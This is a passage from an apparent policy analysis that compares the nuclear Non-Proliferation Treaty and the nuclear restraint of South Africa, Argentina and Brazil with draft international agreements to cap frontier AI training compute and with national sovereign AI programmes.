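However, a government that wants to protect a fuel industry, or hide something, can also use Article VI as an excuse for refusing stricter rules. It is hard to tell such an excuse from a sincere complaint about unfairness. Critics of the link between disarmament and cooperation say the deep cuts in nuclear arsenals after the Cold War brought no noticeable rise in support for stricter rules. Knopf answers that non-nuclear states were never mainly interested in the number of weapons. That may be right, but it makes the link harder to test, because almost any failure to cooperate could then count as a response to the nuclear states' insincerity about disarmament.

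The bargaining also partly backfired. The European Leadership Network argues that when non-nuclear states held back on inspections to win disarmament, they gave the nuclear powers another excuse for doing nothing.

In 2017, 122 states tried another route by adopting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, puts its support at 101 states and reports that its first review conference reached nine decisions by consensus. The treaty is the clearest case of the grievance changing what governments did as well as what they said. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the ban mostly binds countries that had already given up nuclear weapons under the older treaty. States behind the AI frontier could make the same mistake if they banned superintelligence among themselves while American and Chinese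 companies kept developing it.

### Duration, reviews and vague promises

Making the nuclear treaty permanent favoured the states it allowed to keep nuclear weapons, because they no longer needed the other members' consent to keep it in force. Suppose an AI treaty let the United States and China train larger models than anyone else, in return for providing computing capacity to the other members. If the treaty lapsed after ten years unless most members renewed it, Kenya and a hundred other states could refuse to renew it if they hadn't received the capacity. Under a permanent treaty, Kenya could only complain or leave.

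The drawback of a fixed term is that every state has a reason to prepare for the treaty's collapse as the end approaches, for instance by stockpiling chips. Non-nuclear states faced a similar problem in 1995, because a nuclear treaty that might end would have given them less protection from their neighbours. A long term with a real decision at the end may be the best compromise, and the nuclear treaty roughly followed this model for its first 25 years.

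The reviews failed partly because they had no consequences. Husain's note shows that governments knew about this problem in 1968. Burma wanted states to be able to leave the treaty over a failure to disarm, and Romania wanted members to decide on action if the nuclear powers had taken no specific measure within five years. Either clause would have given a bad review some consequence. The consensus requirement made matters worse, since one dispute about Iran could block every other decision. The European Leadership Network suggested dropping the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and letting groups of states adopt their own measures.

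The vague wording of Article VI, the disarmament promise, made the treaty easier to sign because each side could interpret the promise as it liked. When the nuclear powers later wanted stricter inspections, some members no longer trusted them to keep it. An AI agreement would probably face this problem sooner, because inspectors would have to keep changing what they measure as training methods improve, so the leading states would need fresh consent from the others every few years.

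## Why did South Africa, Argentina and Brazil give up nuclear weapons ambitions?

South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the NPT for more than twenty years, then joined in the 1990s, although its terms had not changed. By then, they had already given up what the treaty forbids. South Africa had dismantled its bombs after its war in Angola ended, and Argentina and Brazil had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. The word "ambitions" fits South Africa best, because neither Argentina nor Brazil ever built a nuclear weapon or, as far as historians can tell, decided to build one.

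### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa mines uranium, and in 1971 it started building a plant to enrich it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power station fuel contains about 3% uranium-235, while the uranium in the first South African device to use enriched uranium contained about 80%. The government originally studied nuclear explosives for mining and construction, according to Stumpf (1995), the nuclear official who later chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs. Stumpf writes that the purpose officially became military in about 1977. But F.W. de Klerk (1993), the last president of the apartheid era, said in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* that the decision to build a deterrent was made in 1974.

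In April 1978 the government adopted a three-stage strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened South African territory, the government would tell the United States or another power in confidence that it had them, hoping for help. If no help came, it would announce the weapons or test one underground. The government worried mainly about Angola, where the Soviet-backed Cuban force eventually reached 50,000 troops. The strategy never went beyond the first stage.

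By 1989 South Africa had six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh. Stumpf puts the cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Even a mid-sized economy could therefore afford a small arsenal.

Some officials doubted the value of the bombs while the war was still going on. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019) cites an unsigned foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988 from the diplomatic archives. In it, the ministry asked whom the country could use such a weapon against in so thinly populated a region, and argued that years of deliberate ambiguity had stopped neither sanctions nor attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid. That December, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement providing for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of the Cuban troops.

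De Klerk became president in September 1989 and approved the end of the programme in November. The plant that enriched uranium for the bombs closed on 1 February 1990. Technicians began dismantling the first device in July and had essentially finished the work by the end of June 1991. On 10 July South Africa joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, the only status the treaty allows a country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

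The NPT did not require the government to reveal what it had dismantled, and the government kept the programme secret for almost two years. The ANC and American officials suspected that it was hiding bomb components, and on 24 March 1993 de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament. It took IAEA inspectors until that September to confirm that South Africa had declared all its uranium. The enrichment plant had left more than 270 cylinders of waste, which together held far more uranium-235 than the bombs did, and nobody had accurately measured their contents.

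### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil enriched uranium in plants closed to international inspectors, and both denounced the NPT as a discriminatory treaty that would keep them on the nuclear periphery. Many foreign observers feared an arms race. To test this view, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, questioned former officials from both countries together for three days, using newly released documents. Some Brazilian officers did want a bomb, but they were few and isolated, and neither government seriously expected the other to be able to build one soon. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), which summarizes the same research, also describes the two countries as political rivals whose rivalry never became nuclear.

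Argentina and Brazil had other reasons to want enrichment. Carasales argues that Argentina wanted to master every step of making nuclear fuel to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. In both countries, nuclear technology stood for modernisation and scientific progress, as The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* points out.

Argentina and Brazil were serious political rivals. From 1967 they quarrelled over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná river, just upstream of Argentina. They settled the dispute in 1979, and in May 1980 their military governments signed a first agreement on nuclear cooperation. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had already suggested in 1977 that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry immediately dismissed the idea, but Argentine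 officials liked it and kept returning to it.

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had kept secret. It had told Brazil's president by letter beforehand, and he replied with congratulations. A Brazilian diplomat looked into the plant's electricity supply and concluded that it could not power the compressors needed for large-scale enrichment, which helped reassure Brazil's government.

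Raúl Alfonsín, who became Argentina's elected president that December, proposed mutual inspections in 1985. Brazil's new civilian president, José Sarney, needed the support of the armed forces and would agree only to a working group. Just before the two presidents met at the border in November 1985, Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice changed course to fly over Pilcaniyeu. At the meeting, Alfonsín offered to visit the Itaipu dam immediately to show that Argentina considered the old dispute closed. The presidents declared that both nuclear programmes were peaceful.

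In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had drilled shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste, and President Alfonsín's government decided not to protest publicly. Brazil's president, José Sarney, visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September, before announcing that Brazil could also enrich uranium, he sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín. Ricupero later said it was as if Brazil had tied the game. Brazil's nuclear establishment had resisted limits while Argentina was ahead, and it became easier to persuade to accept them once Brazil had caught up. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant in April 1988, and Sarney saw an Argentine reprocessing plant in November.

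Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, elected presidents of Argentina and Brazil in 1989, turned these visits into legal obligations. Collor had to overrule part of the military. In September 1990 his science minister revealed that the armed forces had given the president a secret 50-page plan for a nuclear weapons programme. The first three rows of the table are based on a list of the agreements in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

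| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | Declaration on a common nuclear policy | A joint system of accounting for nuclear material, and the start of reciprocal inspections |
| July 1991 | Bilateral agreement | A ban on nuclear explosive devices of any kind, and an agency to run the inspections |
| December 1991 | Four-party agreement with the agency and the IAEA | The equivalent of full IAEA safeguards in both countries |
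| 1994 | Treaty of Tlatelolco | Participation in Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone |
| 1995 (Argentina) and 1998 (Brazil) | NPT | Formal membership as states without nuclear weapons |

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which dates its creation to 18 July 1991, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The four-party agreement of 13 December 1991 also brought in the IAEA, so Brazil accepted full inspections more than six years before it joined the NPT. Brazil had objected above all to the treaty's ranking of states and to the power of foreign suppliers. ABACC, which the two neighbours ran as equals, involved neither.

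The former officials may have made the cooperation sound easier than it was. Mallea and colleagues warn that Argentine and Brazilian diplomats like to present it as a great success because they use it to fend off more intrusive international inspections.

### Which explanations fit

The timing of South Africa's decision is consistent with the view that it disarmed because an external threat had ended. De Klerk ended the programme within a year of the agreement on Angola and told parliament that the bombs had become superfluous. But Liberman (2001) concludes in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, based on dozens of interviews with policymakers, that the threat had always been remote and that nuclear weapons were of limited use against it.

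This explanation fits Argentina much less well. In 1982 it lost the Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power, and some Argentine officers then discussed whether nuclear weapons could help secure the islands. Alfonsín still called the British base there a threat while opening Argentina's plants to Brazil. Brazil had no comparable enemy. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote its navy minister of 1979–84, who thought building a bomb would be stupid: "We have no threats." But opinion in the navy was divided. A former navy minister said in 1986 that he would have built one.

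Democracy can't explain the first steps, because they came before it. Military governments in Argentina and Brazil signed the 1980 agreement, and South Africa's white minority government dismantled its bombs before most South Africans could vote. Elected presidents later took the cooperation between Argentina and Brazil much further, and Brazil's President Sarney also used it to assert his authority over the armed forces.

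In South Africa, the prospect of majority rule may also have mattered, though it is uncertain how much it influenced de Klerk. Managers at the state nuclear company wanted to join the NPT quickly in case the ANC took power, according to a foreign ministry note from November 1989. Niel Barnard, the head of the intelligence service, worried that the ANC would end up with the bombs, partly because Nelson Mandela was close to Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. De Klerk never gave this as a reason, and Stumpf had the impression that he did not expect the ANC to act irresponsibly. But de Klerk was about to negotiate with the ANC, so he was unlikely to say so in public.

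Solingen (1994) instead emphasises economic policy, arguing in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that governments seeking to open their economies are more likely to accept regional nuclear controls than inward-looking nationalist ones. This fits the last stage in South America well. Menem and Collor had both promised to bring inflation under control, and their finance ministries thought nuclear programmes used up money and might discourage foreign investors. Argentina and Brazil also founded the trade bloc Mercosur, with Paraguay and Uruguay, four months before they created ABACC. The argument fits the earlier stage less well, because Alfonsín and Sarney had shown each other their secret nuclear plants before the main market reforms began.

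The economic explanation fits South Africa only in part. De Klerk expected that joining the treaty would make it easier to trade nuclear technology, but Stumpf thought it would bring the country nothing while apartheid continued, so political reform had to come first or at least at the same time.

Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* that leaders' desire for a bomb depends on how they see their nation. The few who definitely want one are what he calls "oppositional nationalists", who believe their country faces a hostile outsider and is at least its equal. Argentina's leaders were proud of their nuclear industry, but they did not see Brazil as an enemy the way Indian and Pakistani leaders saw each other. That would help explain why the discovery of secret plants caused so little panic.

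Under Hymans's theory, an important factor in South Africa would be the change of president from P.W. Botha, whose government believed it faced a communist onslaught, to the more conciliatory de Klerk. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticise Liberman for leaving out political psychology. But the Angolan agreement came only weeks before Botha's stroke in January 1989, so nobody can know whether he would have kept the bombs in peacetime.

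Pressure from suppliers backfired at first. In 1976 the United States stopped delivering fuel for a South African research reactor, even though the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. A 1978 law then blocked US nuclear exports to countries outside the NPT. South Africa enriched its own fuel instead, and Stumpf thinks the United States lost what little influence it had. Stumpf worked for the company that had to replace the fuel, so he is not a neutral witness, but Argentine officials also described the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant as a reaction to US policy. Argentina and Brazil responded to the 1978 law by speeding up enrichment and keeping part of the work secret.

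American policy worked better when it offered something in return. In January 1984 an American diplomat told an Argentine colleague that nuclear relations "would improve substantially" if Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear explosives and inspected each other. The United States also helped train Argentine and Brazilian inspectors. It lifted its nuclear sanctions on South Africa after South Africa joined the NPT.

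Liberman finds some support for several explanations of South Africa's decision, and no single explanation covers all three countries. But by about 1990, all three governments saw little military use for a bomb and believed that keeping the option open did considerable harm to their economic and diplomatic interests.

### What the three states kept

None of these states gave up civilian nuclear technology. South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs to make medical isotopes. It also ran a larger enrichment plant for its nuclear power station until 1995, when it closed the plant because of cost. Even so, Tanzania's former president Julius Nyerere regretted that Africa had given up such home-grown skills.

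Brazil kept enriching uranium and developing a submarine reactor. In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) explains that several armed services competed for control of the nuclear programme from the 1970s onwards, and the navy won. It had argued against weapons and wanted nuclear propulsion. Since the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, the navy could accept the treaty without losing its main project.

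Brazil has refused the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. The refusal also protects Brazil's enrichment technology and submarine project from closer scrutiny, so slow disarmament is probably only part of the reason. At ABACC's 30th anniversary, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi praised the agency but said that Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear programmes had grown and would benefit from safeguards to match.

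South Africa used its record to gain influence over the NPT. At the 1995 conference, it presented a plan to extend the treaty indefinitely and helped persuade the other members to accept it, according to van Wyk and Möser. South Africa continued to press for disarmament, and in 2019 it ratified the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### What made restraint acceptable

The NPT was as unequal in 1998 as in 1968, but by then these three states gave up very little by joining. In Verdier's terms, the value of the weapons had fallen below their cost, so a small reward was enough to get them to join. Argentina and Brazil had already agreed with each other to equal limits, which suited their economic plans, and their civilian nuclear industries could continue.

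Reciprocity played a smaller part in South Africa. Cuba withdrew its troops from Angola as part of a mutual settlement, but South Africa dismantled its bombs unilaterally. Barnard and others drew up a "wish list" of concessions they wanted from Western governments in return for South Africa joining the NPT, but van Wyk and Möser report that nobody passed it on to Washington or London.

Three cases are a small sample, and Argentina's and Brazil's decisions depended so much on each other that they are barely separate cases. All three countries changed course around the end of the Cold War, when much else was changing. Unlike India, none of them bordered a hostile nuclear power. Their shared history also does little to predict their views on AI, since South Africa signed the September 2026 Call while Argentina opposes regulating AI in advance.

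Ricupero's remark about tying the game suggests that near-frontier states might accept a limit more easily once they have caught up with their rivals. But mutual inspections between, say, Japan and South Korea would not cover American and Chinese systems.

An AI limit would also be harder to design without restricting civilian technology. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched it is, so Brazil could keep its fuel industry and still rule out a bomb. But a large AI model that helps doctors may also be able to break into computer systems, and a compute cap would restrict both uses.

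## How would the proposed AI agreements treat states that are behind?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties on advanced AI, and most would hold every member to the same limit on training. The drafts differ more in who would enforce the limit and who could change it. In the most detailed draft, the United States and China would do both, and either could stop a training run in a third country.

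### What the drafts would ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10^21. The 10^24 limit was low even in 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute, and 20,000 H100s could reach the limit in a day and a half. The ban also covered possession and use, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4.

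Later drafts kept the number but made the limit less strict for the leading companies. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Companies could keep running the models they already had, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

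If the agreement had taken effect at the end of 2026, that exemption would have let OpenAI keep selling access to GPT-5, which took about 66 times the permitted computation to train, while no Brazilian company could have trained a model on that scale. Brazilians could still have downloaded Kimi K2.5, which is also above the limit, because MIRI sees no practical way to stop people from using published models.

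MIRI would also restrict the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. Otherwise developers could build ever stronger models under the cap. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The research restriction would be the same for everyone, but it could hurt developers with few chips more, because they probably depend more on better methods. Under Miotti's treaty, an international agency would study the most powerful systems on behalf of all members, and national programmes would have to stop.

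### Who would inspect and who would decide

An Executive Council would govern MIRI's agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would set policy, appoint the head of the technical body, approve surprise inspections and amend the text. Either country could veto any decision. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

Suppose the University of Nairobi wanted to train a Swahili model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a twentieth of the limit, but above the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts. The university would have to open its code and data to the technical body and use only methods on an approved list. It would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The inspection system may also include chips that the Council can switch off remotely.

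MIRI gives three practical reasons for this arrangement: the United States and China lead in AI, each would insist on checking the other for itself, and a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. The Council could also admit more members. MIRI likens the Council to the board of the IAEA, but that board has 35 members, most of them without nuclear weapons, and none has a veto.

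Limits on AI do not technically require a great-power council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same FLOP limits but shares power more widely. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. Every member has a vote in a general conference. Of the 15 seats on the executive council, five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. The conference elects the other ten, with seats for every region. Most decisions need only a majority, so the elected members could outvote the permanent five.

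The University of Nairobi would have an easier time under this draft. It could go ahead with its plans if the agency did not respond within 30 days, and the agency would normally keep the details from other governments. But Kenya would have to help pay for the agency, because all members share the budget on a scale based on UN contributions, while in MIRI's agreement only the Council's members pay.

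### What would happen to states outside

MIRI expects nearly all other states to join if the United States and China do, partly because of their influence and partly because governments would come to understand the danger. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre that they believed was being used to develop superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

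Leaving the agreement would be harder than leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Miotti's text is much milder and has no trade penalties for outsiders.

The history of the NPT only partly supports MIRI's expectation. Superpower pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan, but Argentina and Brazil held out for more than twenty years, and India never joined. Holding out would be harder with AI because hardly any country could make its own advanced chips, whereas Brazil learned to enrich its own uranium. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so the stock of chips outside the agreement would shrink.

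But MIRI's proposed agreement would also depend on the hold-outs more than the NPT did at its founding. MIRI estimates that if the United States and China halted development, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, at least if Washington and Beijing preferred bargaining to sanctions. Small states have less to bargain with, and MIRI worries that the cost of monitoring, which would be large relative to their economies, could deter them from joining.

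### Could middle powers act first?

A follow-up to the paper that described the "Vassal's Wager" proposes an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a state pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise in agreed steps, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. They could borrow the technical limits from MIRI's agreement.

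The plan relies on rivalry between the United States and China. As the coalition grew, either country could hurt the other by joining, so each might eventually prefer joining to being the last one outside.

Reaching 20% of the world's population would be difficult. The 20 countries that launched the September 2026 Call have about 6%. Adding India would be enough, but without it the coalition would need roughly Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh together. India claims a right to build its own models, and Nigeria has rejected what it calls paranoia about AI.

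The export ban would also depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, because of TSMC and ASML, and on South Korea, which has two of the three main producers of the memory that AI chips need. A coalition that included all three could seriously damage American AI companies, but even a large one might have very little effect without them.

Critics of the plan point out that the United States could threaten or reward each member separately to make leaving early attractive, even though the coalition promises to share the burden of American retaliation. South Korea, for instance, still relies on American troops, as it did when it gave up its plutonium plant in the 1970s. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for leaving, and concede that the coalition would need leaders who believe that superintelligence threatens their country's survival even if an ally builds it.

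Forethought recommends nearly the opposite strategy, in which middle powers help the United States beat China and use America's need for them as leverage. A government that can get a good deal this way has less reason to join a coalition against Washington. The coalition also has to form early, because if either superpower expects to have superintelligence within two to five years, it may accept enormous economic losses to get it first.

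### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Even a pause that both superpowers wanted could become unstable, because they would probably keep adding chips. Gan considers two countries that stop improving their AI models while their computing capacity doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to match the leader's frozen model. After a year, it would have four times as many chips and could do research about twice as fast, so it would need only 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. The gap between their models would be the same, but the leader would have less time to detect cheating and respond.

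Inspectors therefore have to work faster. In Gan's example, a secret programme is not worth the risk if

chance per month of discovery ≥ 0.383 ÷ months needed to catch up

Inspectors need a monthly discovery rate of 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months, where 0.383 comes from the assumed benefits of cheating and cooperating. With a catch-up time of 12 months, that rate is about 0.032, or roughly one discovery every 31 months. At 5.7 months, it is about 0.067. Neither country values the pause enough to pay for a rate above 0.056, so the agreement fails once the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. The agreement lasts until month 32 if inspections cost half as much, and never starts if they cost twice as much.

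The payoffs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it is a problem for long pauses. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the pause in the example.

Gan does not discuss third countries, but the argument implies that an agreement could restrict their access to chips. The easiest way to halt AI progress is to stop adding chips, and MIRI's agreement lets the Council limit how many the world produces each year. If it did, India would face a pause on new data centres as well as new models. Gan also finds that a follower with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, so the leading powers would have a security reason to keep others from gaining chips.

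None of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) specifies what would end the whole treaty. Finke recommends that an AI pause last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. The compute cap would rise in steps as developers met those conditions.

A rising cap is less useful to states that are behind than a fixed one. American companies with spare chips could move to each new level immediately, while a Korean developer might still be working towards the old one. The effect on states that are behind would depend largely on how long each step lasted and who had a vote in the new organisation.

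Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, which leaves out Japan, South Korea and India. The paper recommends letting a member withdraw on four months' notice. That number comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train at the limit. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. In this scenario, members have a reason to end the restraint if a lagging country catches up.

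### Uniform caps and two-tier rules

The table classifies the drafts by how they treat members. All except Miotti's treat non-members more harshly than members or assume that non-members will face pressure to join.

| Draft | Who must sign | Training limit | Who controls the limit | How it ends | Type, and what decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Open to all states | 10^24 FLOP | A future international agency | The agency shows it can build advanced AI safely | Uniform cap: Article II bans even existing systems above the limit |
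| If Anyone Builds It | Open to all states | 10^24 FLOP | A 15-member council, usually by majority | No fixed term | Mostly a uniform cap: Article IV binds all members equally, though Article III reserves five council seats |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China, then others | 10^24 FLOP | The United States and China | When the Council agrees that it is safe | Mixture: Article IV binds all members equally, but Article III gives two of them a veto |
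| Middle-power coalition | States with 20% of world output and population | Could adopt MIRI's | The members together | Not fixed | Uniform cap: the same red lines apply to the superpowers |
| Finke | NATO countries and China | A cap like MIRI's | A new organisation | A fixed period, then rising caps | Uniform cap: one limit rises for all members |

MIRI's agreement would treat states less equally than its FLOP limit suggests, because it exempts existing models. American and Chinese companies could keep models that others would no longer be allowed to build. Gan models a pause rather than drafting a treaty, but that pause would freeze both countries at their current positions and leave the follower behind.

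### How far the comparison with the NPT holds

The NPT let five states keep weapons they had already tested. No state has superintelligence, so every state could forgo it without having to disarm. This makes a fair treaty easier to write than it was in 1968. But the leaders have better models and more chips, and a treaty has to specify what happens to those. Under MIRI's agreement, a company could keep a large model only if it had trained it before the agreement entered into force, so that date would work much like the NPT's cut-off of 1 January 1967.

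The NPT could also survive some failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons, but the treaty still limited how many other countries did. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so it cannot accept even one exception, and its agreement therefore allows attacks on data centres in countries that never signed. A government that doubts the danger would see only that staying out of this agreement could bring much harsher treatment than India faced for staying out of the NPT.

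Inspectors have no measure like uranium enrichment to separate harmless AI models from dangerous ones, but they might be able to separate training from use. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so linking chips with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing use. MIRI's proposed agreement would also permit exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, though the United States and China could each veto them.

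This separation works only as long as running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, MIRI judged that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through their own research. By September 2026, Amodei warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If that is right, inspectors would also have to check what the chips are working on, which is much harder to do and more intrusive for every country with a data centre.

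Supporters of a compute cap reply that inspectors can count chips, as they count fissile material. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global register that follows chips from the factory to the buyer. They favour computing power as the trigger for a pause because inspectors can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, and because few companies make the chips. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Both groups want a halt, so they have an incentive to be optimistic, but the estimates for the largest sites are plausible because those sites use so much electricity.

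The reply is convincing for today's frontier training, but the same number of chips can do more every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that better methods will make any fixed threshold outdated, and suggest that experts revise it regularly. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, then after a little over four years 10^22 FLOP would achieve what took 10^24 at the start. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

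MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are meant to keep inspectors from having to search for ever smaller computers. If governments rejected the restrictions as too intrusive, those searches would have to include universities in countries that had never come near the AI frontier.

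## Do governments with their own AI programmes oppose limits?

Governments with their own AI programmes seem no less willing than others to support controls on frontier AI, as long as those controls are limited to testing and reporting. France and the United Arab Emirates both have such programmes, and each signed one of the two declarations of autumn 2026, but neither has endorsed a cap on training. Most of the draft treaties set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would stop several national programmes from training another model as large as their last one.

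### What the main programmes have

Governments call these efforts sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres or chips under their own jurisdiction and control. That control is never complete. Nvidia, for example, supplies the processors for 52% of the infrastructure projects tracked worldwide by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*).

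France relies on a private company, Mistral, which raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). South Korea's Samsung led the round, and Nvidia and ASML took part. Mistral will spend the money on computing for training, but the sum is less than 1% of the $500 billion that Leicht estimated a group of democracies would need for frontier models over four years.

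Mistral had already borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia processors, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). It also wants up to one gigawatt of data centres across Europe by 2030. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that almost none of this capacity existed in August, and that customers were paying in advance for about five years of computing with no way to leave early. One of the first five customers was Caisse des Dépôts, a financial institution owned by the French state. Microsoft has promised to use part of the capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (La Clé Publique, 2026). Europe's best-known alternative to American AI therefore buys its chips from one American company and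 has another as a major customer.

The United Arab Emirates trained one of the first large national models, Falcon 180B, in 2023, using Amazon's cloud. Since then it has put more of its money into data centres and stakes in AI companies, so it could profit from frontier AI without building frontier models itself. The state-owned group G42 is building a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI among its partners, and the investment company MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

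They also export computing. In February 2026 G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. Joshi reports that it will have Emirati funding and that its data will fall under Indian rules. It will run at 8 exaflops (8 × 10^18 operations per second), about the peak speed of 8,000 H100 chips if both figures refer to the same kind of arithmetic. That would be around 0.05% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the machine will be among the most powerful AI systems in India.

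India's own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of a little over $1 billion for five years. It offers companies cheap access to more than 38,000 processors and has supported Sarvam, a start-up that trains models for Indian languages.

South Korea's government runs a contest in which developers compete for chips and data, and the winners are supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because part of Naver's entry came from a Chinese model. The government did not demand the same independence in hardware, and Nvidia has promised South Korea about 260,000 processors.

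Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which develops an Arabic model and plans to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. Japan plans to spend about ¥1 trillion (more than $6 billion) over five years on a domestic model that its manufacturers could use in robots.

Switzerland's Apertus is different because it has no shareholders. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, though they still relied on Nvidia chips. They released it in September 2025 with its training data and code, so that anyone could check how they had made it.

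### What the programmes are for

Joshi names national security, economic competitiveness and culture as the main motives for sovereign AI. These motives are less useful for predicting a government's view of a frontier cap than what its programme needs to succeed.

A programme for language and culture needs a model that writes a language such as Tamil or Arabic well, but the model can be a year or two behind the best. Developers often build one by training an existing model further. Singapore's SEA-LION project, for instance, trained a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta on another 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), many of them in South-East Asian languages, using about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's proposed agreement would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, so Singapore could do this again, but inspectors would monitor the training.

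Security of supply means that hospitals and ministries can go on using AI if a foreign company or government cuts them off. A cap on training does not threaten that security, because a country can still use its own chips to run the models it already has, but limits on chip production do. India's government might accept a ceiling on model size and still reject a treaty that let the United States and China decide how many processors the world makes each year.

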